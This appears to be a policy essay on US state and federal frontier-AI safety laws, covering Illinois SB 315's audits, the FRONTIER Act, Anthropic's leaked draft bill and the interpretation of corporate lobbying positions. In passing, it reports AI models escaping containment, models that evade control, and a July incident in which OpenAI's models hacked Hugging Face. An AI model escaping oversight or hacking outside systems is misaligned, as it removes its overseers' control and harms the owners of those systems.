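In April Anthropic supported SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. The bill would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and Munis reports that it would also have made them liable for some harms to children. In May the sponsor moved the proposal into SB 315, a stalled bill from 2025. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) dates the first amendment to 11 May. The version that passed kept the rules on catastrophic risk but left out those on child safety.

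SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. From January 2028, these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also hire an outside auditor every year to check that they have done so.

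Under the Act, the auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier AI safety and to unredacted versions of the developer's published safety documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

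A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Only the state's attorney general can seek these fines. But the Act leaves rights under other laws intact, so the victims of a disaster could still sue a careless developer. SB 3444 would have blocked such suits.

*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the audit checks only whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether the framework is any good. It also points out that some existing frameworks are too vague to audit. A company that promises only that it "may also solicit external expert input" keeps the promise whether or not it asks anyone. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, so auditors who want to be hired again have some reason to be lenient.

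The law is still probably better with the audit than without it. An auditor with access to a company's documents could help settle disputes like the one in California over whether OpenAI had kept its safety commitments. The cost is unlikely to be a burden for companies this large. Even a $3 million fine would be at most 0.6% of a covered developer's yearly revenue.

That also makes the companies' support less impressive. Both already published safety frameworks, and Anthropic had helped to shape the bill. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that senators amended it after recommendations and requests from Anthropic, the state's emergency agency, the group Secure AI, and Senate Republicans. The amendments postponed a deadline from 2027 to 2028 and clarified that the bill created no civil liability, but also added disclosure duties and fees. WTTW does not say which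 change came from whom, so Anthropic may have asked for stricter terms, looser ones, or both.

The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

### What the rule of thumb would have said in April and in July

Someone who knew only the companies' stated positions would have reached the following conclusions.

| Bill | Whose position | April 2026 | July 2026 |
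|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | OpenAI | Supported it, so it is bad | Disavowed the shield, so it is good |
| SB 3444 | Anthropic | Opposed it, so it is good | Opposed it, so it is good |
| SB 315 | OpenAI | Was backing SB 3444, so no answer | Supported it, so it is bad |
| SB 315 | Anthropic | Supported its forerunner, SB 3261, so it is bad | Supported it, so it is bad |
| SB 315 | NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress | Audit text not yet filed, so no answer | Opposed it, so it is good |

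An observer who judged SB 3444 by OpenAI's position would have correctly rejected it in April but concluded by July that it was good, although its text had not changed. An observer who relied on Anthropic's position would have been wrong in both months.

Suppose an observer started at 60%, used the likelihood ratios from the first hypothetical country (1.5 for opposition and 0.25 for support), and treated the two companies' positions as independent. The observer would have put the chance that SB 3444 was good at 36% in April and 77% in July. But OpenAI's reversal should have lowered the estimate, if it changed it at all. A company that stops defending a provision that protects it most likely does so because the provision has become too embarrassing to defend.

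An observer's judgment of SB 315 depends less on the date than on whom the observer listens to. The law looks bad judged by the two developers' support and good judged by the trade associations' opposition, though some of the associations' members are also developers.

### Trade associations as a second channel

NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) both asked Governor Pritzker to veto SB 315. Bos (2026) wrote for NetChoice, in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, that Pritzker should at least strike out the audit requirement. Bos argued that AI safety auditing had no recognised standards, licences or oversight, so companies would have to "hire non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits". CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), sent three days later, made the same argument.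 Both letters state that "no credible or standardized ecosystem" exists for such audits, so they should not be counted as two independent opinions.

The argument has some force. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and Bos is right that it sets out no way to develop such standards for frontier AI. CCIA wanted Illinois to find out first whether qualified auditors exist, as Virginia had decided to do. NYU Stern replied that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law would encourage people to develop the expertise. The reply is fairly convincing for an audit this modest, because auditors can check a company's conduct against a written plan without agreeing on how dangerous a model is. If auditors are still not ready in 2028, Illinois could postpone the requirement, as American regulators postponed some toy testing in 2009.

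NetChoice's other objections were weaker. Bos warned that start-ups would suffer most, but only companies with more than $500 million in revenue need an audit. Bos also predicted that AI development would move to other states, but moving would not help a developer much. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the law reaches any developer whose models are accessible to users in Illinois. In testimony on 26 May, Bos had also attacked a ban on releasing models with "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a rule about children's emotional distress. Neither provision was in the text the Senate had passed five days earlier, and both complaints were absent from the June letter.

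Whether these associations spoke for OpenAI or Anthropic depends partly on who belongs to them. In a court declaration for NetChoice, Cleland (2026) lists Google, Meta and Amazon among the group's members, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. In its letter, CCIA describes its members only as a broad range of communications and technology firms.

The clearest overlap is with TechNet, a lobbying group for technology executives. TechNet has announced OpenAI as a member and, separately, welcomed Anthropic. On 20 May, TechNet's representative told an Illinois committee that the bill's audits would require "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to Capitol News Illinois. The outlet also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Unless the two companies had left TechNet by then, they were supporting the bill while their own association criticised its audit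 requirement, the main difference between the bill and California's law.

This can happen without bad faith, because an association has many members and two of them may lose the argument about its position. Most of the companies on NetChoice's list, such as Airbnb and Netflix, do not compete to build frontier models, but they may worry that audits will spread to other kinds of software.

It can also be useful to a company. Axios' *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024) reports that growing companies want groups like TechNet partly "to fight off any bills they don't want". A developer that disliked the audit could endorse the bill, take the credit, and hope TechNet got the audit removed. A developer that wanted the audit would make the same endorsement, so an observer could tell the two apart only by knowing what each said inside TechNet, such as whether it asked the group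 to drop its objection.

Google, Meta and Amazon could likewise benefit from NetChoice's campaign without signing anything. Bos wrote that the views in the letter are not necessarily those of NetChoice's members, so a reporter could not safely attribute them to Google. Unlike the insurers behind the misleading mailings of 1988, members of a trade association don't need to hide their involvement, because they can keep their views of a bill private even when their membership is public.

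### The audit that New York removed

New York's legislature had earlier passed a similar audit requirement in the RAISE Act, its own law on frontier AI, but the requirement was removed during negotiations over the final text. NYU Stern says these lasted months and involved "heavy industry influence", and Transformer also attributes the removal to industry opposition. Neither names the companies that opposed the requirement.

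A company's position on the final RAISE Act therefore does not show what it thought of audits. A company could have worked to remove the audit and then truthfully said that it supported the law. In April 2026, according to Munis, OpenAI cited its collaboration with legislators in New York and California as evidence that it supported safety rules. It had lobbied against at least the California law.

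The missing audit requirement matters less now that Illinois has one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states' laws are similar enough to act as a national standard in practice, since developers operate their models in all three. A developer is likely to use one framework everywhere, so an auditor hired under the Illinois law would in effect also check the company's commitments in New York and California.

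This similarity also gave OpenAI a reason to support SB 315 that had little to do with audits. OpenAI had told Munis in April that it hoped state laws would inform a national framework, and another law in the same form would bring that framework closer. OpenAI gave much the same reason for having supported SB 3444, a far worse bill, so its interest in uniform rules is poor evidence of whether any one of them is good.

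The Illinois law makes it harder for a weaker federal rule to replace the audit. All three states let developers comply with certain federal rules instead of some state ones. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that only Illinois requires those federal rules to also include independent audits. Congress could still override the state law outright.

### Risk evaluations in Massachusetts

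A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate goes further than the Illinois law. It would require big AI developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess the catastrophic risks of their models. Anthropic backed the proposal, but Google and OpenAI did not, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

The rule of thumb again gives two answers, so a comparison with Illinois is more useful. An auditor there could approve a developer that followed a weak safety framework. An evaluator in Massachusetts would examine the danger itself and might catch an unsafe model even if its developer had kept every promise. Checking three times a year would also shorten the time a new model could go unexamined.

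But the objection that NetChoice and CCIA raised in Illinois applies more strongly to this proposal. An evaluator would have to do more than compare a company's records with its published plan, and NYU Stern says experts generally agree that benchmarks for AI safety remain contested. Evaluators using different tests might reach different conclusions about the same model, and a developer could then hire whichever one it expected to be lenient. Frequent evaluations would also cost more and leave less time for each.

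OpenAI's different positions in the two states are consistent with its interests. It accepted a yearly check against a framework it writes itself, but did not back repeated outside evaluations of its models. It might have feared the cost or an unfavourable finding, or sincerely doubted that anyone could do the evaluations well. Anthropic could have believed that the evaluations would prevent disasters, or expected to pass them more easily than its rivals.

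Massachusetts could investigate the doubt about evaluators by having two or three of them assess the same model separately and comparing their findings. If they broadly agreed, the case for requiring evaluations would be much stronger. If not, it would make sense to develop better tests first.

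## AI developers' calls for federal rules and Anthropic's draft bill

A federal law could override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and stop Massachusetts from adding a stricter one. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking for binding national rules, though they disagreed about the Massachusetts proposal.

OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked Congress to pass mandatory AI safety rules before it adjourned. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists his requests, which included common methods for testing and independent assessment, incident reporting, and an evaluation that a model would have to pass before release. Six days later, Lehane met lawmakers in Washington and endorsed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. CBS News' *OpenAI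 backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI had never before backed a federal requirement of this kind, and that it supported parts of the bill.

In June, Anthropic had published its own proposals, which called for governments to be able to block dangerous models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026) reports that by mid-September Anthropic and Microsoft were warning about safety alongside OpenAI. Anthropic was also showing a confidential draft bill to a few congressional offices. The draft leaked in October and was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in several places.

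### The capture argument

David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation against Anthropic. In October 2025 he wrote that the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state rules that he thought were hurting start-ups. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in a paper the same year that AI safety rules are prone to capture, as rules on other new technologies are.

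The argument holds even if everyone at Anthropic is honest. Frontier developers know more than anyone else about how their models behave, so legislators ask them which dangers to regulate and which tests to require. A developer will recommend the tests it already runs, which a newcomer would have to build from scratch. The developer's warnings also frighten the public, which makes legislators more willing to pass the rule. The same company can therefore be both Yandle's Baptist, who supports a rule on moral grounds, and his bootlegger, who profits from it.

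Sacks has since warned that safeguards for advanced systems could burden smaller companies and independent developers more heavily, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. The same article mentions people on social media who suspect that Anthropic's strategy would put open-source competitors at a disadvantage. Their suspicion is reasonable because, as with SB 1047, a law that expects developers to be able to suspend their models suits closed models better than open ones.

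Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Sacks in 2025 that start-ups were among the company's most important customers and that harming them would make no sense. His argument holds for the many start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models, but not for a start-up that wants to train a competing model.

The thresholds in the bills are a better reply. The FRONTIER Act adds duties as a developer grows, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

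| Developer | Who is covered | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development | Keep a licensed evaluator who can inspect records at any time |

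*The FRONTIER Act counts revenue and spending over the previous three years.*

A company that spends $1 billion on AI in three years spends about $333 million a year, so a yearly audit costing $1 million would be 0.3% of that. The burden is far smaller than the one on small toy makers in 2008, for whom testing could have cost more than their whole revenue. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, says the bill covers only a handful of companies (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

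But the rival an incumbent fears most is probably larger than a tiny start-up. It may be a company that has just spent its first billion dollars, which would have to follow the audit rules. An audit fee won't stop such a company, but a delay of several months or an evaluator who dislikes open models might. Whether the FRONTIER Act would create either obstacle depends on rules the Commerce Department has not yet written.

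### The race argument

Developers have an innocent reason to want a rule that binds them. Suppose two developers can each be careful or rush. If both are careful, each earns 3. If both rush, each earns 1, because their models are unreliable and customers stay away. If only one rushes, it reaches the market first and earns 4, and the careful one earns nothing.

| What one developer earns | Its rival is careful | Its rival rushes |
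|---|---|---|
| If it is careful | 3 | 0 |
| If it rushes and there is no penalty | 4 | 1 |
| If it rushes and the penalty is 2 | 2 | −1 |

Without a penalty, a developer that rushes earns 4 instead of 3 if its rival is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival rushes. Both developers therefore rush and earn 1, although both would prefer to earn 3. With a penalty of 2 for rushing, a developer that rushes earns 2 instead of 3 if its rival is careful, and loses 1 instead of breaking even if its rival rushes. Both are therefore careful and earn 3, and neither incurs the penalty.

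A company worried about AI can rush and still sincerely ask the government to punish rushing. People sometimes say it should slow down by itself instead of asking for a law, but in this example its earnings would then fall from 1 to 0 and its rival would keep rushing. Anthropic made this argument in 2025 when it endorsed SB 53. It said that without such a law, developers could come under growing pressure to cut back their safety work to compete.

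However, the rule works only if the expected penalty for rushing is high enough, which in the example means above 1. A penalty of 2 is therefore enough only if the chance of being caught is more than 50%. If lenient inspectors reduce that chance to 30%, the expected penalty is 0.6, and both developers go back to rushing. The rule must also be enforceable against both developers, and an American law can do little about a foreign company that gives its model away for anyone to download.

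Now suppose there is no race. Both developers are already careful because their customers insist on it, and each earns 3. A third company expects to make a profit of 1 by entering the market. Its arrival would start a price war that would leave each established developer with 1. A new rule requires paperwork that the established developers already have but that would cost the entrant 2. The entrant would now lose 1, so it stays out, and the other two continue to earn 3.

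Each established developer gains 2 from the rule in both stories. The public gets safer models in the race, but in the second story customers miss out on lower prices and nothing becomes safer. The developers would have the same reason to support the rule in either story and could give the same speech about safety, so their support cannot show which story is true. Both could also be true, if the developers were racing and feared a newcomer.

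A rule's exemptions and its standards for inspectors can help show whether a developer supports it to end a race or to keep out a small entrant. A developer that wants to end the race needs inspectors who catch its rivals, and loses little if the law exempts a small entrant whose models are not dangerous. One that wants to keep the entrant out needs it to pay for compliance, and doesn't care whether the inspectors catch anybody.

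### Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act

Politico published Anthropic's draft on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson said the draft put into legislative form the proposals the company had been advocating since June. Both the draft and the FRONTIER Act would have outside evaluators assess the biggest developers, let the government act against a dangerous model, and override some state laws, and they differ mostly in how they would do these things.

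| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Commerce licenses and oversees them | They register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
| Risk that justifies blocking | 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
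| Who has to prove it | Commerce, at a hearing the developer can request after the order | Commerce, before the order |
| State laws overridden | Rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risk | Much the same, and states could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk |
| Later rules | Commerce sets minimum standards and can update them | Commerce can never set standards for evaluators or for safe models |

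The information about the draft comes mainly from *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Anthropic's draft bill would let a developer pay its evaluator as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Evaluators who find an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of LawAI objected that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome checks.

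Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had made the same point about Illinois's SB 315. He wants a regulator that sets standards for auditors and can revoke their licences, which he thinks Illinois lacks the capacity to do well. The FRONTIER Act also leaves the developer to hire its evaluator, but the evaluator is licensed and could lose that licence. The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office, which audited the airlines' forecasts in 1977, to report every year on whether evaluators are still independent of the AI industry. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, takes this requirement as a sign that the bill's drafters remembered what went wrong in finance.

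The effect of a licensing requirement depends on how strictly the agency applies it. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of concerns about AI safety. A lax Commerce Department could license everyone who applied, and the two texts would then differ little in practice until a stricter Secretary took office.

Self-certification doesn't fit the race argument well. If developers can choose lenient evaluators, the chance of catching developers that rush may be too low for the rule to work. But it doesn't fit the argument about shutting out competitors either, because an entrant could easily hire cheap, undemanding evaluators. It looks more like the choice of a company that wanted to limit outsiders' power over it.

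Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can block a model with a provisional order, which lapses after 45 days, and then a final order, which lapses after 90. The developer usually gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. It can also request a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can appeal to a court. If these remedies fail or the developer never uses them, its model could be blocked for 135 days before the Secretary has to make a new finding.

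Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce must persuade a federal court before it can block a model, with a case separate from anything an evaluator has said. The court owes no deference to Commerce or to the evaluators. It must consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

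A judge would be unlikely to overlook that harm, because Commerce would have to prove a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage to win. But the instruction still favours the developer when the evidence is uncertain. It probably would be uncertain in an emergency, because much of what Commerce knew would come from an evaluator the developer had chosen.

Anthropic had a strong private reason to want a judge involved. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar the company from letting foreign nationals use its model Fable 5. Bullock writes that Anthropic had no hearing first and in practice had to withdraw the model from everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the export laws unprecedented. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply-chain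 risk, and preparing to sell shares to the public. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, concluded that Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against it more than the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone.

That fear is only partly selfish. A government that can shut down a model at will can also threaten a developer for political reasons, which would harm the developer's customers and the public. But the FRONTIER Act deals with much of this through expiry dates, hearings and appeals. The remaining question is who carries the risk while officials and judges argue. Under FRONTIER, the developer may lose sales on a model that turns out to be safe, whereas the draft may expose the public to one that turns out to be dangerous. With at least 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage at stake, it seems better for the developer to carry the risk, provided the hearing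 is quick.

Hashim writes that the draft would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Stanciuc reports that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending one. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause, which makes the Secretary's orders the only way for a federal body to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The objection applies more strongly to the draft because its one remaining way to stop a model is slower.

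The two texts would preempt state laws in much the same way. Both would override California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 while sparing laws that protect children. An earlier version of the Obernolte-Trahan bill went much further, suspending for three years any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Bullock thought this would probably have suspended a Texas law against building systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material. He judged that version the best federal framework yet proposed but still worse than nothing, because of what it would have stopped states from doing. He also wrote that a federal law that overrode only the state rules it replaced would be a very reasonable compromise, and the FRONTIER Act comes close to that.

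Anthropic's draft would replace less and override slightly more. State legislatures and courts could no longer suspend a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Calvin thinks this would make it harder to get a court order against a frontier developer than it is under existing law.

The FRONTIER Act gives Commerce 180 days to begin setting minimum requirements for safety frameworks and evaluators. To show why such requirements matter, Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms. California has no realistic way to ask for more, but minimum requirements would give Commerce one.

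Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce could not set such standards and the states would lose their power to do so, so only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim finds this indefensible from a company whose co-founder, Jack Clark, thinks AI might be fully able to improve itself as early as next year. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on auditing AI developers, said a law that overrides state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

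Anthropic's draft bill is better than the FRONTIER Act in some places. Hashim sees meaningful improvements in its provisions on how developers secure their models, what happens when a model escapes containment, and the risks of automating AI research. Congress could add these provisions to the FRONTIER Act without accepting the rest of the draft.

The FRONTIER Act has gaps too. *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that it gives the government a lot of information but lets it act only on very large dangers. A developer has to report losing control of a model even if nobody is hurt, so the commentary expects any escape from a test environment to count. Unlike California's law, the Act would then cover the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. But the Secretary could suspend the model only after finding an imminent risk on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.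 The sponsors' summary mentions no order for cases where an evaluator finds a developer's precautions inadequate but no disaster imminent, though a developer that breaks its evaluation duties can be fined up to $1 million a day.

An observer who distrusts whatever companies want would have rejected Anthropic's draft, and rightly, because it is worse than the FRONTIER Act. But the same observer would have distrusted FRONTIER's audits because OpenAI endorsed them, even though they are one of the better parts of the bill. Someone who trusted Anthropic as the safety-minded developer would have wrongly supported its draft.

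### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him at length. Cimino said congressional offices had wanted to see what Anthropic's proposals might look like as a bill. He said the draft left out some things the company would like to become law, and that some of the company's ideas, such as those in an essay by Amodei about pacing AI development, were too new to put into legal language.

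Cimino largely conceded the point on preemption. He said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He also said the company would revise the draft to make clear that states keep an important role, including in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a developer's ability to shut down its models. Mowshowitz called this better than standing by the text but still unacceptable, because the draft was not the very strong standard that Anthropic itself had made a condition of preemption.

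Cimino defended the court petition by comparing it with how the government handles urgent dangers in workplaces and chemical plants, and said that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse. Mowshowitz replied that the comparison weakens Anthropic's case. In a workplace emergency, a court can order the danger stopped before the employer has received notice, and the harm is usually small enough for society to recover from. He wanted the government to be able to block a model first and argue about it afterwards.

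Cimino said that the draft's thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to look at them again. Their origin is a fair defence against the charge that Anthropic invented high thresholds to protect itself. FRONTIER's thresholds are almost identical, so critics who prefer that bill have to accept similar ones. But FRONTIER covers more kinds of danger, such as chemical and nuclear weapons, while Politico's summary of the draft mentions only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control.

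In early December, Amodei said he had not read the draft himself, according to EconoTimes. He said his team had gone beyond its task by turning concepts into a complete document, and that the draft's language on preemption was too broad. He added that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed and that he would personally join its lobbying in the coming months. EconoTimes mentions no revised text, so lawmakers have a promise to change the preemption clause but little indication of what will happen to the clauses on evaluators and courts.

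### How a weak rule can keep out a stronger one

A weak rule can be better than no rule and still harm the public by blocking a stronger one. Suppose a weak federal law is worth 2 to the public and costs a developer 1, while a strong law is worth 10 and costs 10. Congress or a large state might pass the strong law in the next few years, but not if the weak one passes first and overrides state laws.

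| Chance of the strong law if the weak one fails | Expected public benefit of waiting | Public benefit of the weak law | Developer's expected cost of waiting | Developer's cost under the weak law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 40% | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The public should take the weak law at 15% and wait at 40%, but the developer prefers the weak law in both cases. The public's answer changes at 20%, and the developer's at 10%. The developer could truthfully say that it was asking for a law that cost it money, but its support wouldn't show which row describes the real world.

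Preemption is one reason a weak law can block a stronger one. Another is that Congress rarely returns quickly to a subject on which it has just legislated. Even a draft can weaken a bill already under discussion, since members who find FRONTIER too strict can now point to a text from the developer best known for caution. Hashim had this in mind when he wrote that Anthropic's bill could end a good opportunity for AI policy. He argued that stronger state laws were coming, and that the summer's escaped models and employee warnings had made strong federal rules more likely than when Obernolte and Trahan wrote theirs.

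The record supports him only in part. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on 23 July, the day Obernolte introduced it, with no further action listed. If strong laws keep failing, a modest one may be the best available. But the CSIS comparison ends before the Hugging Face hack, and legislators may have changed their minds since.

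A weak law does less harm if Commerce can strengthen it later, because a strong law is still possible. So the draft's ban on new standards matters more than its thresholds. In the example with a 40% chance, suppose the weak law left a 25% chance of getting the strong one later. The public could then expect 2 from the weak law plus a quarter of the extra 8 from the strong one, which is 4, the same as from waiting.

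Companies also have an ordinary reason to want preemption. Following one set of rules is cheaper than following fifty, and the public need not lose anything if the federal rule is as good as those it replaces. Obernolte and Trahan, who don't run AI companies, also want a single standard. A developer's support for preemption becomes suspicious when the federal law would override state rules without replacing them. In 2025, several large developers supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws, which would have done that. Anthropic opposed preemption then, which is one reason its draft surprised people.

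### Supporting regulation and supporting a text

A developer could describe both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft as a national standard with independent evaluators and a power to stop dangerous models. Anthropic could have described its draft this way all summer without misleading anyone, but critics learned what the company wanted only when they could see who would choose the evaluators and what the Commerce Department would have to prove.

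OpenAI published a federal blueprint on 2 June, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The blueprint proposed building national rules out of recent and pending state laws. In September Lehane endorsed FRONTIER's audits, but his reported endorsement did not cover the Secretary's power to suspend a model for 45 days without a court order. OpenAI could likewise support that power, oppose it or quietly try to weaken it while still supporting other parts of the bill. Stanciuc, reporting Lehane's proposals, wrote that a company that asks for regulation usually wants to be regulated in a particular way.

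Anthropic's draft is more informative than a public statement because Anthropic wrote it for legislators, in words they could have enacted, and didn't expect the public to read it. It is still an imperfect guide to what the company wants, since it may have been a cautious opening offer or, as Amodei suggests, the work of a team that went too far. Lawmakers could learn more by asking each developer to mark up the FRONTIER Act and publish the result. A developer that wanted to end a race should readily accept licensed evaluators, and one that removed them from the bill would have to explain why.

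### Political spending

Companies' political spending is another way to check what they say. In August 2025, investors and executives announced Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it favoured a light national framework over separate state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own super PACs. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

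Anthropic's $20 million donation to help elect legislators who might regulate it is consistent with its public support for rules. The donation is more convincing than a statement, because a company that secretly wanted no rules would be funding its opponents. But it cannot show which rules Anthropic wants. Someone who relied on it in the spring would have expected a stronger draft bill than the one that leaked in October.

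The money on OpenAI's side is harder to interpret. Brockman gave his own money, and OpenAI can fairly say that an executive's donations are not company policy. He also made his commitment a year before Lehane called for mandatory national rules, so it may reflect a view that the company has since abandoned. But Lehane was reportedly also involved with Leading the Future, so a legislator could reasonably connect the group's spending with OpenAI. If Leading the Future spends against members of Congress who vote for the FRONTIER Act, Brockman will be helping to defeat them for supporting audits that OpenAI has endorsed.

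## Studies that compare business positions across many rules

A large sample of rules would be more convincing than individual cases, which either side can choose to suit its argument. A defender of the rule of thumb could cite airline deregulation and the USB-C port requirement, which companies fought and which turned out fairly well, while a critic could cite DuPont's support for the CFC treaty. Lupia's exit poll of many voters covered only one ballot, and Kennard's lobbying data on thousands of companies cover a single bill.

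### Business groups and average citizens

The best-known large sample comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics*, a 2014 article by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. It covers 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured a proposed change in policy. For each question, Gilens and Page estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income. They also recorded which powerful interest groups, including business lobbies, supported or opposed the change, and whether the government adopted it within four years.

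One study found a correlation of about −0.10 between business groups' positions and average citizens' preferences. A correlation of −1 would mean that the two always moved in opposite directions, and 0 would mean that they had no consistent relationship. Business groups were therefore slightly more likely to oppose a proposal if average citizens liked it.

Suppose that business opposed half of all proposals and the public favoured half. A correlation of −0.10 would then mean that business opposed 55% of the popular proposals and 45% of the unpopular ones. If every popular proposal were good and every unpopular one bad, business opposition would have a likelihood ratio of 1.22. An observer who thought a proposal was 60% likely to be good would raise that to 65% on learning that business opposed it, or lower it to 55% on learning that business favoured it.

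If legislatures consider both rules that move money to customers and rules that mostly create paperwork, the ratio should be about this close to 1, because the two kinds have largely offsetting effects on it.

But the correlation could also be weak because public opinion is a poor measure of a rule's quality. People can favour a proposal in a survey without working out who would pay for it. Californians voted for Proposition 103, and it is still unclear whether they benefited. Pollsters also tend to ask about proposals in the news, which leaves out technical rules such as how many samples of a toy a laboratory must test. Many of the questions were not about regulating companies. And adding up business groups' positions hides disputes between companies, like the one between Apple and Epic.

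Gilens and Page's study became famous for a different result, which came from a single statistical model that used all three sets of preferences to predict whether a change happened. The coefficient was 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens, which would mean that average citizens had almost no influence of their own. Several journalists described this as oligarchy.

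Bashir (2015) showed that the method could easily have missed the influence of average citizens, because they and the affluent mostly want the same things. He simulated data in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, and the method still estimated it to be near zero in more than 20% of trials. In the real data, average citizens got their way roughly as often as the affluent when the two disagreed.

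Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reached a similar conclusion in *When do the Rich Win?* A passage quoted in Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016) says that the rich and the middle class agree more than 90% of the time, and that the rich win only slightly more often when the two disagree. The magazine also reports Gilens's counterargument that the political system favours the status quo, so the size of a majority matters as well as which side has it. In May 2026, the political scientist Peter Enns pointed out in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens"?* that people at the 90th percentile cannot stand in for the super-rich.

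These disputes are about who influences policy, so they don't affect the −0.10 correlation. But influence matters in studies of only the rules that pass. If business opposition stops many proposals, those that pass anyway may have had unusually strong evidence or public support. Enacted rules that business opposed could then be better, on average, than the full set of proposals it opposed. The model is little help in estimating the size of this effect, because it explains only about 7% of the variation in whether changes happened.

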